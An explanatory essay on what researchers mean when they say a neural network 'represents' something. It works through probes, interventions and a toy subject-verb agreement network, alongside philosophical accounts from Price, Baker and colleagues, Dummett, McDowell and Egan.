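# What "represents" means in claims about the inside of neural networks

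## What do researchers mean when they say that a network represents something?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of intermediate steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for those steps by adjusting the network's numerical settings, called weights, until its outputs on a large set of examples are good enough. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should stand for, so researchers in a field called interpretability try to find out afterwards. They often describe their findings with the word "represents", saying for example that a network represents whether a noun is singular or plural, where a city is, or whether a sentence is true.

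"Represents" can express claims of different strengths. The weakest is that some internal state varies reliably with the property (covariation). A stronger claim is that the rest of the network uses the state in a way that fits the property. The strongest is that the state has a definite content, which can be true or false of the case at hand regardless of who interprets the network. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

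### Layers and activations

A network computes in layers. In the simplest design, which *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) sets out in its background section, each layer takes in a list of numbers *a* and produces a new list *a′* by the rule

*a′* = σ(*Wa* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of weights, so each number in the new list starts as a weighted sum of the old ones. The list *b* shifts each sum up or down, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that works on each number separately. One common choice replaces every negative number with zero. The first list is the input and the last is the output. The lists in between belong to the hidden layers, and each position in a hidden layer is a unit, or neuron. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input.

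Language models have a more elaborate design, the transformer, but the same vocabulary applies. The model receives text in pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position. Each layer adds to the numbers in that list, and at the end the model produces a score for each token that could come next.

An activation with a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and much of the research concerns directions in that space. A direction is a fixed weighting of the units, and activations can lie at different distances along it. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons proved hard to interpret. One neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

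In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Harding divides a network into two systems at the layer under study. The upstream system turns the input into the activation at that layer, and the downstream system turns the activation into the output. Covariation between inputs and activations depends on the upstream system, while the use of those activations depends on the downstream system. A researcher can therefore learn a great deal about how activations covary with inputs without learning how the network uses them.

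### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what that state is about. In a thermometer, the vehicle is the height of the liquid and the content is the temperature. In a network, the vehicle could be a unit, a direction or a whole activation. Harding prefers to treat the pattern of activations across all the inputs in a task as the vehicle.

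Interpretability researchers often blur the distinction between contents (what is represented) and vehicles (the parts of the network that represent it). Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the common term "feature" sometimes names a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the Golden Gate Bridge. The confusion matters because the two senses go with separate lines of research. One concerns contents, such as whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only facts about which words occur together. The other concerns vehicles, such as whether the model represents these facts with single neurons or with directions spread across many of them, and answering that question leaves the question about contents open.

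### A thin usage and an explanatory one

In everyday machine learning, "representation" is a loose term. Harding observes that it is often a synonym for "intermediate activation", so any internal state of a network counts. Textbook definitions are slightly narrower. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes representations as transformed versions of the input that capture information relevant to later tasks, and cites Bengio, Courville and Vincent, who say the transformation is meant to make useful information easier to extract. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, quote a well-known 2015 account of deep learning by LeCun and colleagues, in which each layer transforms the representation at one level, "starting with the raw input", into a more abstract one at the next. On that account, even the unprocessed pixels of a photograph are a representation.

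This thin usage does little harm and has some benefit. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, notes that people commonly call a hidden layer's activity a "representation of" the input, and that this lets them study its mathematical properties without first settling whether it is a representation in any richer sense. But the statement is almost uninformative. If every hidden activation represents the input, then saying that layer 12 does so means only that layer 12 depends on the input.

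The other usage appears when researchers explain behaviour. Harding gives two invented examples with real models. In the first, BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has been trained further to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. In the second, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, is given a sentence in which a doctor tells a patient that "she was unwell" and is asked who was unwell. It answers that the patient was. When "she" is changed to "he", it answers that the doctor was. The proposed explanation is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male.

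Neither explanation would make sense on the thin usage. Saying that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male picks out one of the countless properties with which its activations vary, and implies that GPT-3 would have answered differently without this representation. The BERT explanation also attributes a mistake to the model, because "waltzes" is a noun and the supposed internal state represents it as a verb. Harding does not insist that either explanation is true, and allows that talk of what models represent might turn out to be misleading altogether. But Harding argues that nobody can check such an explanation without an account of what representing a property involves.

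It is debatable how far apart the two usages are. Harding treats them as different senses of one word. Williams and colleagues suspect that even people who call every activation a representation do so because they presume that activations encode information the network can exploit. If they are right, people who use the word this way are often making an explanatory claim that nobody has yet tested.

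A recent example of the explanatory usage comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel a given emotion, for 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions to get one direction per emotion. The model's activations along these directions varied with the emotional content of new texts. When the researchers added the "blissful" direction to the activations for certain activities, the model's preference for those activities rose by an average of 212 points on a rating scale like the one used for chess players. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Anthropic's summary describes the representations as patterns that "activate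 in situations" and "promote behaviors" that the model has learned to associate with an emotion, so it uses "representation" to cover both covariation and use.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers who want to say that a network represents a property usually rely on one or more of four methods.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the network's activations alone. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about the property. But Barez and colleagues warn that this may be "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

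An attribution score measures how much an input, or a part of the network, contributed to an output. Many methods calculate it from the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if that input or part changed slightly.

A feature label is a name for a direction or unit that an algorithm has found in the activations without instructions about what to look for. A person or a language model chooses the name by examining the inputs on which the direction or unit is most active and looking for what they have in common.

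In a causal intervention, researchers change an internal state and compare the network's output before and after the change. They may delete the state, shift it along some direction, or replace it with the state that a different input produced.

Barez and colleagues build two of these kinds of evidence into their definition of a feature. They define the feature for a concept *c* as a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, whose level of activity is "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of *c*". "Predictive of" means that the feature covaries with the concept, so that knowing how active the feature is allows a good guess about the concept. A probe may be enough to establish this. "Causally relevant to" means that the network uses the feature, which takes an intervention to establish. The causal part can only apply to the expression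 of the concept in the network's output, because an activation cannot put a word into a text that the network has already received. This reading fits the survey's explanation that turning the feature up or down should change behaviour related to *c*.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a different standard in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability. They define a feature as a subspace, meaning any direction or set of directions, and require further evidence to establish whether it means anything. They are correspondingly strict about "represents". If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, they accept that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

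Neither definition mentions correctness. If a feature for dogs activates on an image of a fox, it is a slightly worse predictor of dogs under the survey's definition, but the definition gives no basis for calling the activation false.

### A network with two hidden units

Subject-verb agreement in English is a good place to study these differences. The subject and the last noun before the verb are usually both singular or both plural, but only the subject determines the verb's form. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though "cabinet" is closer. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) made agreement a standard test in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They gave a network the words before the verb and had it predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases.

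That figure is less impressive than it looks. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the subject is the last noun before the verb in the overwhelming majority of English sentences, so a network could score well by making the verb agree with the nearest noun. A better test uses sentences in which that noun differs in number from the subject. The shortcut always fails on these sentences, while the network of Linzen and colleagues failed on 6.5% of those with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural ones. The network had clearly learned something better than the shortcut, but the nearest noun still influenced it somewhat.

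Subject-verb agreement has remained a test case for far larger networks. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) studied it in six language models, the largest more than two hundred times the size of the smallest. Schiffman measured each model's preference for plural verbs by adding its scores for "are" and "were" and subtracting those for "is" and "was". In all six models, a single direction governed the choice of verb, and flipping the activation along that direction reversed the preference.

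A toy network can reduce the problem to its bare bones. Each sentence has two properties. *N* is the number of the subject and *C* is the number of the noun nearest the verb, and each is +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Both values are equally common (in the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues only 32% of subjects were plural, but an even split keeps the arithmetic simple). *N* and *C* agree in 90% of sentences. The network has two hidden units, *h*1 and *h*2, with

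*h*1 = *N* and *h*2 = *C*

and its score for a plural verb is

*y* = 2 × *h*1

A positive score favours the plural and a negative score the singular. These rules allow four kinds of sentence:

| Example | *N* | *C* | Share of sentences | *h*1 | *h*2 | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets … | +1 | +1 | 45% | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The keys to the cabinet … | +1 | −1 | 5% | +1 | −1 | +2 |
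| The key to the cabinets … | −1 | +1 | 5% | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| The key to the cabinet … | −1 | −1 | 45% | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network always gets the verb right. Its downstream system is the single multiplication that produces *y*, which does not include *h*2. The network therefore never uses *h*2, even though that unit always matches the number of the nearest noun.

Trained networks can also contain information that a probe can decode but that plays no causal part in the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports this in small transformers trained on strings of brackets, and again in a pilot with subject-verb agreement.

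On the thin usage, *h*2 is a representation simply because it is half of the hidden activation. It meets the predictive half of the survey's definition of a feature but not the causal half. Baker and colleagues sort notions of representation by whether a state carries information, is usable or is in fact used. They say that whether idle states like *h*2 count as representations "may again depend on who you ask". The philosopher Huw Price has separate terms for tracking the environment and having a role inside a system. The unit *h*2 tracks *C* perfectly but has no role in the network, which leaves open whether the network represents *C*.

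## How does tracking the world differ from having a role inside the system?

In *Two Readings of Representationalism*, a 2008 lecture at Tilburg, Price argues that tracking something and having a role inside a system are different properties, and that philosophers have used one word for both. His argument is a reason to think that the question of whether the idle unit *h*2 represents the number of the nearest noun has two answers, one for each property.

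### Two notions under one word

Price calls the tracking notion e-representation, where "e" stands for environmental or externalist. His examples are the needle of a fuel gauge, which moves with the fuel level, and a barometer reading, which moves with the air pressure. In each case a feature of one system varies with a feature of another, or is at least "intended to". Price says the variation usually has a causal basis. A state can also track something inside the body, as pain and thirst do.

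The other notion is i-representation, where the "i" stands for internalist or inferential. In this sense, a state or sentence represents because of its "position or role in some cognitive or inferential architecture". For example, the sentence "The keys are in the drawer" supports the conclusion that the drawer is not empty and conflicts with the claim that the keys are in the car. Someone could map all of these connections without examining any link between the sentence and actual keys.

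Price calls the two notions "two distinct species". He rejects the ideas that they are rival theories of the same thing and that an inner role is just a sophisticated means of tracking. His evidence is fairly light. He presents the distinction as a hunch about what a survey of philosophy and cognitive science would find, and he did not carry out the survey. In the lecture that followed, *Pluralism, 'world' and the primacy of science* (Price, 2013), he makes the looser claim that they are two "nodes, or 'attractors'" for the notion of representation.

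### Why Price separated them

Price was writing about language, not neural networks. He asks his audience to imagine a child matching each sticker in a sticker book to an outline in a picture. Many philosophers think of true statements this way. Each statement is true because it matches some fact, and natural science supplies the picture. But there seem to be more stickers than outlines. "Torture is indefensible" looks true, but no fact in physics or biology matches it, and statements about probability and causation raise similar difficulties.

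Expressivists such as the philosophers Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that some awkward statements, such as moral claims, don't describe the world. In their view, someone who condemns torture expresses an attitude rather than describing a moral fact. But people also call moral claims true or false and draw conclusions from them, just as they do with descriptions. An expressivist therefore needs a loose sense of "assertion" for everything that is used like a claim and a strict sense for claims that describe something.

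Price thinks that expressivists already explain moral talk without using the strict sense, so they could drop it everywhere. To explain what all assertions have in common, he borrows the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that an assertion is a move in a "game of giving and asking for reasons". Capps (2014), in *Radical Pragmatism*, applies this idea to a hard case, the claim that the Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV. On Capps's reading of Price, even this claim is a representation because of the inferences physicists can draw from it.

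Price separates two assumptions that philosophers usually hold together. The first, which he calls the Content Assumption, is that people use language to pass around sentence-sized packets of information. The second, the Correspondence Assumption, is that every packet is about some piece of the world, in much the same way. Price keeps the first and sets aside the second, so a sentence can have content that speakers use in reasoning whether or not it tracks anything. Like deflationists about truth and reference, he concludes that once we get to language, "truth" and "reference" don't name any useful general relation between words and the world.

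### Two ways to go wrong

Price thinks people confuse the two notions because each involves a constraint from outside. A fuel gauge that shows "full" when the tank is empty gives a false positive, breaking a pattern of covariation that either normally holds or was intended by its maker. A driver who says the tank is full is also wrong by another standard, under which passengers can ask for the driver's reasons and the driver ought to take the claim back. Price compares this standard to winning at chess, which nobody can understand without understanding what it is to play. The standard is external to any one speaker, so it is easy to mistake for the constraint on the gauge.

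A network can violate the constraint on covariation without being subject to the norms of giving reasons. Suppose noise flips *h*1 to +1 on "The key to the cabinet". This is a false positive against the pattern *h*1 = *N*, and the network will choose a plural verb. But the unit has made no claim that it could defend with reasons or withdraw. Whether a broken pattern is enough for misrepresentation depends on what makes one pattern the right one.

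Price defines i-representation broadly. He says that the inner role may be "causal–functional" or "logico-inferential", and the published version of the lecture, which Capps quotes, adds "perhaps computational". In the network, the unit *h*1 has a computational role because the score *y* depends on it. However, this role involves much less than the role of an assertion among speakers. When the network multiplies *h*1 by 2, the multiplication only causes the result, whereas a speaker who accepts a premise ought to accept what follows from it, and others can hold the speaker to that.

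Price says that separating the two notions is most worthwhile when the role is of the "rich, normative, linguistic" kind. His arguments about moral and scientific language therefore don't directly support any claim about activations. But his point that tracking and role can occur separately still applies to them, and *h*2 shows this without any philosophy of language.

### Does the old division come back?

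Price wanted to do without strict and loose senses of "assertion" and "fact", but one objection is that his own distinction makes it easy to reintroduce them. A content could count as a fact in the loose sense if it is true by the norms of reason-giving, and in the strict sense if it also tracks the environment. Moral claims would then again rank below claims about fuel levels, and Price's disagreement with the expressivists he set out to improve on would be largely about wording.

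The lecture does not answer this objection directly, but it suggests a reply. The old division was supposed to separate genuine assertions, which belonged to the strict class, from claims that only resembled them. Price's account of what makes something an assertion applies equally to every claim and never mentions tracking. In a later paper, Price extends the expressivist approach even to the vocabulary of natural science. Tracking then distinguishes some assertions from the rest without making them more genuine.

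This deals with the ranking but leaves the dividing line in place. Someone could likewise decide that only a state with both properties, such as *h*1, "really" represents anything. The distinction neither rules out nor favours that definition, so anyone who adopts it needs a separate reason.

### Thermometers, maps and chatbots

*Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) divides e-representation into two kinds, based on how a representation keeps up with what it is about. Physical e-representation works by direct coupling, which is typically causal. For example, the mercury in a thermometer would still rise and fall with the temperature in a world without observers. Symbolic e-representation needs people to maintain it. When Pittsburgh builds a new street, somebody has to redraw the map.

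For Leighton, symbolic e-representations are the i-representations that people are entitled to treat as being about the world. Being entitled takes more than treating them that way, since otherwise a community could make anything represent anything. People must be able to challenge a claim in public, and they must give it up if it proves wrong. Observations, instrument readings and failed actions must also be able to count against it. If someone says a train arrives at three and none has come by a quarter past, people should stop relying on the claim. On Leighton's minimal view, practices like these are enough. Other theories add requirements, such as a speaker's intentions, causal links between words and things, or a function that comes from a history of selection.

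Leighton holds that the outputs of language models clearly are i-representations, since they largely preserve the inferences between sentences and change in response to correction. Whether they are also symbolic e-representations depends on which of the additional requirements one accepts. Leighton also distinguishes being sensitive to norms from being responsible to them. A chatbot that apologises and corrects itself is sensitive to a norm about errors, but Leighton denies that it owns its earlier statement as a commitment. It is unclear whether this denial extends to future systems, because Leighton says in one place that better training would not make chatbots responsible to norms, and in another that the analysis covers only current GPT-like systems.

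All of this concerns the text that a model produces. A user can challenge that text in conversation but has no comparable way to challenge an activation in layer 12. Activations fit Leighton's physical kind better because they vary automatically with the input, whether or not anyone is observing them. They vary most directly with text. A direction that separates French cities from German ones responds to words about cities, and it is connected to the cities themselves only through the people who wrote the training data. Leighton notes that causal theorists disagree about whether this kind of link is enough to connect a model's words to the world.

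### Information, usefulness, format and use

Baker and colleagues draw finer distinctions, with experiments on brains and networks in mind. They separate four aspects of an internal state. The state carries information about something if it statistically depends on that thing. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. A rat searching a maze for food has no use for the texture of the walls, unless it is looking for a place to climb out. The format is usable if a later stage could readily extract the information. Signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes much more processing. The state is used if it makes a causal difference to what happens later.

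From these aspects, Baker and colleagues build three levels of thinking about representation. At Level 1, a representation is a state that carries information. At Level 2, it is a state that the system could use, so its usefulness and format also matter. At Level 3, it is a state that the system does use. Each level suits different questions, and they insist that later levels are not more correct than earlier ones and need not include them.

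At Level 1, researchers can ask, for example, whether a layer keeps everything a task requires (sufficiency) and discards everything else (minimality). In the toy network, *h*1 alone is sufficient and minimal for choosing the verb, while *h*1 and *h*2 together are sufficient but not minimal.

However, Level 1 generally cannot identify one thing that a state represents. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell could equally represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. The toy network has the same problem, because *h*1 equals *N* in every sentence but also equals *C* in 90% of them. Baker and colleagues exclude spurious dependence, but the dependence between *h*1 and *C* is hard to call spurious when the two nouns regularly agree in the sentences the network receives. Level 1 also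 cannot account for error. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information as before.

Level 2 studies often train a linear decoder, which is a probe that can only take weighted sums of the activations. If the decoder succeeds, it supports what Baker and colleagues call a "how possibly" explanation, which shows what information the system has available for a task and where. Level 2 also helps explain what a network's later layers contribute, which is puzzling at Level 1. These layers can put information about an input into a more usable format, even though processing can never add to that information. Level 2 also allows for states that are not about the present, such as activity in a mouse's brain that traces a route the mouse has never taken.

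A drawback of Level 2 is that the researcher has to choose the task and the decoder. Two researchers who choose differently may report different representations in the same layer, and there is no way at Level 2 to tell which choice was right. Level 2 evidence also cannot show that the system uses the information the decoder extracts.

Level 3 is meant to explain how the system works. When a person watches a field of moving dots and judges which way it is drifting, their brain carries information about the direction of many individual dots, but perhaps only some of that information affects the judgement. Researchers found that interfering with the visual area MT changes monkeys' decisions in tasks like this. Baker and colleagues apply the same standard to language models. An internal state that correlates with a concept meets Level 2, but showing that it meets Level 3 requires an intervention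 with predictable effects on the output.

Even so, a causal role may not settle what a state is about. Biologists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also leaves out states that will matter only later. For example, a person who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound may get no use from it until they learn the language. Baker and colleagues think Level 2 suits such cases better.

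Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question, so use doesn't require a little person inside the system who reads the representations. The user of *h*1 is the final multiplication. Nothing in the network uses *h*2, but a researcher with a probe can. Baker and colleagues discuss such outside users, including a security system that identifies people by their brain activity, regardless of what that activity does for the brain. A probe's success with *h*2 shows that the unit is useful to the researcher, but it is easy to mistake this for a finding about how the network works.

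Baker and colleagues also have informal evidence that researchers mean more by the word than they can show. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, they asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. Some people thought at Level 3 and published at Level 2, or thought at Level 2 and published at Level 1. Nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and included only people who chose to stop at the poster, so it is weak evidence of how common the gap is.

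### A role without tracking

The toy network contains a state that tracks without having a role. The opposite case needs one more part. Suppose the network writes whole passages and can use either the present or the past tense. Before each passage, a random number generator sets a flag *f* to +1 or −1, and *f* keeps that value until the passage ends. The network chooses the verb from the sign of *y* and the value of *f*:

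| | *f* = +1 | *f* = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| *y* positive | are | were |
| *y* negative | is | was |

Both "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet were on the table" are good sentences, so neither value of *f* is a mistake. The flag's role is to keep the tense the same throughout a passage, and reversing it halfway through would change every later verb. But *f* is independent of the nouns in the sentence and of anything the passage is about. It carries information about the random number generator, but only in the sense that any effect carries information about its cause. If *f* has any content, it is more like the instruction "use the past tense" than a report that could be accurate or inaccurate.

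A counter would be a less clear example, because one that adds up the words written so far tracks the number of words, and Price allows the tracked thing to be inside the system.

The two schemes sort the three states as follows, with "role" in the thin, computational sense:

| State | What it tracks | Role in the network | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*1 | *N* always, *C* in 90% of sentences | Sets the number of the verb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
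| *h*2 | *C* always, *N* in 90% of sentences | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| *f* | Nothing in the sentence | Sets the tense of the verb | Only of the random number | Depends on the task | Yes |

The unit *h*2 meets Level 2 even though the network ignores it. A network with the rule *y* = 2 × *h*2 would choose the right verb in 90% of sentences, so *h*2 carries information relevant to the task in a format that a single multiplication can read. Whether *f* meets Level 2 depends on whether keeping the tense consistent is part of the task. The flag meets Level 3 while carrying no information about the sentence, so the levels are not nested.

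Someone could accept every entry in the table and still ask whether *h*2 really represents the number of the nearest noun. More measurements would not answer that question, because we already know all the rules of the toy network. Baker and colleagues think that, in neuroscience, the question of which notion is the real one is no longer pressing once there are several legitimate notions with different uses. They add that some theories of mind and understanding seem to require more than any of their three levels provides.

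## When is "represents" a modest description, and when a substantial claim?

When two researchers disagree about whether *h*2 represents the number of the nearest noun, one may be using "represents" as shorthand for "the unit always matches the noun." The other may mean that the unit has a content, which would be false if the unit were +1 when the noun was singular. This disagreement is separate from the distinction between tracking and having a role, because a researcher can report either property as a plain fact or offer it as the basis of a real content. A debate about language supplies some vocabulary for the disagreement.

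### Modest and full-blooded theories

The philosopher Michael Dummett asked what a theory of meaning for a language ought to achieve. Such a theory would systematically give the meaning of every word and sentence. Dummett calls a theory modest if it explains the language only to someone who already has the concepts its words express. A full-blooded theory also explains what it is to have those concepts.

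A translation manual is plainly modest, as Özaltun (2022) points out in *Should We Be Modest?*. A manual that pairs the Turkish "kare" with the English "square" helps only readers who understand "square". Dummett thought the American philosopher Donald Davidson's more ambitious theory was modest too. The theory derives the conditions under which sentences are true from axioms such as "'Moses' denotes Moses". Someone who has never heard of Moses can tell from the form of this axiom that it is true, without knowing who Moses was.

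Dummett objected that modest theories treat language as a code, as if people first had thoughts and then put them into words. Suppose a child can sort square things from other things before learning to speak. This ability doesn't explain how the word "square" comes to express the concept, even though learning the word may look like attaching a label to a concept the child already has. A theorist could add that the child has an inner, non-verbal representation of squares, but Dummett replies that "we still have the question what makes it a representation of that concept". The same question arises when someone finds a direction for squares in a network's activations.

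John McDowell's *In defence of modesty* (1987) argues for a modest theory, one that "gives no account of the concepts expressed by primitive terms". As Özaltun reconstructs the argument, Dummett's objection works only if listeners receive mere sounds and have to guess at the thoughts behind them. McDowell denies this. People who know a language hear what others are saying, so a theory can mention thoughts without treating them as hidden. McDowell also doubts that speech would still look rational if we described it without mentioning what anyone says. Dummett wanted a full-blooded theory to show that speech is rational, so such a theory may be impossible by his own standards. Özaltun largely agrees with McDowell on this, but thinks Dummett could still ask what makes words have the contents that listeners hear in them.

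Dummett's pair of terms classifies theories of meaning, but it can also be applied to individual claims about what something represents. A researcher who says in the modest sense that *h*1 represents the subject's grammatical number is describing a pattern in the network with a concept readers already have. The substantial claim is that the unit itself has this content, and a researcher who makes it must explain what gives the unit that content.

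McDowell's defence does not apply to activations, because it depends on speakers hearing meaning in each other's words, and nobody hears meaning in a list of numbers. A modest claim that a network represents something needs a more ordinary defence, such as that it is a convenient way to report measurements.

Covariation and use can each support either sort of claim:

| | Modest attribution | Substantial claim |
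|---|---|---|
| Covariation | "*h*2 represents the number of the nearest noun" means that *h*2 always matches it. | Because *h*2 dependably matches the nearest noun, it has a content about that noun, which could be false. |
| Use | "*h*1 represents the number of the subject" means that *h*1 matches the subject and sets the verb. | Because the network uses *h*1 to match the verb to the subject, *h*1 has a content about the subject, which could be false. |

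Researchers might make any of these claims by saying that a unit "represents" a noun's grammatical number. To go from a modest description to a substantial claim, a researcher needs an argument about content.

### Why deflationism makes "represents" cheap

Some philosophers think that nobody should look for such an argument, because words such as "true" and "refers" do not stand for anything deep. Traditional theories of truth try to identify what truth consists in, such as correspondence to the facts or coherence with a set of beliefs. Deflationists think that these theories share a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), the mistake is to assume that truth has a nature of the kind these theories describe. Deflationists instead start from the equivalence schema:

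The proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*.

The proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white. Many deflationists hold that there is little more to know about truth than equivalences like this one. The word "true" is still useful, because it lets someone endorse everything a witness said without repeating it. A deflationist about reference takes the same view of statements such as "'Paris' refers to Paris".

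Part of the attraction is that truth belongs to the same puzzling family as reference, meaning and content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* says that for truth, at least, "there is less to be puzzled about here than one might expect".

"Represents" can get the same treatment. On a deflationary reading, the sentence "The keys are on the table" represents the keys as being on the table simply because that is what it says. Accepting this requires no theory of how words connect to the world. Golub applies this approach to the dispute in ethics between realists, who think that moral claims describe moral facts, and expressivists. Both sides can agree that moral sentences have content, but they are usually distinguished by how they explain it. Realists appeal to a representational relation between words and the world, while expressivists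 appeal to attitudes. Golub argues that a deflationary approach to representation may remove even this difference.

Activations, though, require an extra step. The equivalence schema applies to propositions we can already state, and *h*1 = +1 is not a sentence of English. Researchers have to translate it as "the subject is plural" before they can say that the state is correct if and only if the subject is plural. The schema gives no reason to choose that translation over "the nearest noun is plural", since it works equally well with either. Any content that researchers assign to a state will give it correctness conditions, so having them is no evidence that the assignment was right.

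### Egan's gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan works out in detail how scientists could talk about content without making a substantial claim. She begins with a machine that adds. One mapping, the realization function, groups the machine's physical states by causal role into numerals, which are the vehicles. A second mapping, the interpretation function, assigns a number to each numeral. The machine computes addition if, for example, the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause it to enter the state that stands for 5.

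Egan thinks vehicles are real and compares them to genes. Biologists group chemical structures into genes by what they do, ignoring some chemical details, but genes are still real.

The next ingredient is the mathematical function that the system computes. In a standard theory of early vision, the visual system takes in the intensity of light at each point of an image and calculates how quickly the intensity changes across it. Egan accepts that the system's states have mathematical content, in that they stand for the function's inputs and outputs. But this content is not about the outside world, since a system could in principle perform the same calculation on sound.

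Egan then adds an "ecological component", which consists of facts about how internal states covary with things in the system's normal environment. For example, sharp changes in light intensity usually occur at the edges of objects, so the calculation helps an animal see. Together, the function, the mechanism that computes it and these environmental facts form what Egan calls the "theory proper". She thinks these are enough to explain why the system succeeds and why it sometimes fails.

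For Egan, everyday content, such as "there is an edge here", is only a gloss on the theory. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability scientists want to explain, such as seeing where things are, and helps them keep track of how information moves through the system. Early in a project, it can also stand in for a mechanism that nobody has found yet. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises her 2025 book, adds that a gloss lets scientists classify a system's runs as accurate or mistaken, and that states have accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss.

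The choice of gloss depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain. A scientist who studies the frog's place in its environment may say that its brain state represents a fly, while one who studies how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks this choice has limits. For example, a theorist could interpret a system's states as share prices only if those states tracked the market.

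In the toy network, *h*1 is a vehicle and the network computes *y* = 2 × *h*1. The ecological component is that *h*1 always equals *N* and equals *C* in 90% of sentences. These facts explain every verb the network produces. A researcher interested in how the network reads its input might gloss *h*1 = +1 as "the subject is plural". Another interested in its output might gloss it as "the verb should be plural". Both glosses fit all four kinds of sentence.

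Egan applies the account to artificial networks. A neural network model posits representations if it treats patterns of hidden activation as causes of the ability it explains and a gloss assigns contents to those patterns. In an explanation of how the toy network chooses verbs, *h*2 does not meet this condition, because the unit plays no causal part in that choice.

### Can the gloss be kept out of the theory?

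One objection is that scientists do not treat content as optional. Egan discusses the philosopher William Bechtel's example of place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular location. Bechtel says that the goal of the research was to find out what these cells represent. Egan replies that the achievement was to discover what the cells respond to and how they affect the rat's behaviour. After that, in her words, the "theoretical heavy lifting is done". The toy network supports her. Once we know that *h*1 equals *N* and that the verb depends on *h*1, adding that *h*1 represents *N* does not predict any new behaviour.

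Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that Egan cannot be a realist about vehicles and leave content outside the theory if researchers need content to find the vehicles. Experimenters find vehicles by looking for signals that correlate with a variable they care about, such as a feature of a stimulus, and they treat that variable as the content. They then revise their ideas about the vehicle and the content together. For example, they may first identify the vehicle as one cell and later as a whole population.

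In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan says the two confuse content with the facts that help determine it. The relation between a neural signal and an experimental variable is an objective part of the theory. A provisional content can help someone discover a vehicle without being an essential property of that vehicle.

This seems right for the toy network, where anyone can label sentences by whether their subject is singular or plural without assuming that any unit is about subjects. It is less clearly right for directions in a large network. An activation space has infinitely many directions, and a researcher who trains a probe for grammatical number picks one because it predicts grammatical number. An intervention could show, without relying on the label, that this direction is part of the mechanism.

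Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, questions whether content is a gloss just because it is indeterminate. We cannot specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but this does not show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Orlandi adds that a state can have real content in one system even if a similar state would mean something else in another. For example, an aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what context.

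Orlandi is right that ignorance of a content is not evidence of its absence. But we know all the rules of the toy network, and they still don't favour "the subject is plural" over "the verb should be plural". A realist has to find some further fact that does, perhaps about how the network was built or trained. The philosopher Shea proposes that certain causal explanations fix content, and argues that this makes content no more dependent on our interests than properties in other sciences are. Egan replies in *Content is pragmatic* that Shea's account arrives at one definite content only by appealing to such interests.

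In *Representation and Mental Representation*, Rupert argues that Egan overlooks what cognitive science is trying to explain. Much of its data concerns relations between an organism and other things. Suppose a unit in someone's head becomes active when John is near and helps to produce behaviour directed at John, such as saying "Hi, John". The behaviour to be explained already involves John, so calling the unit a representation of John is no more of a gloss than calling the behaviour a greeting to John.

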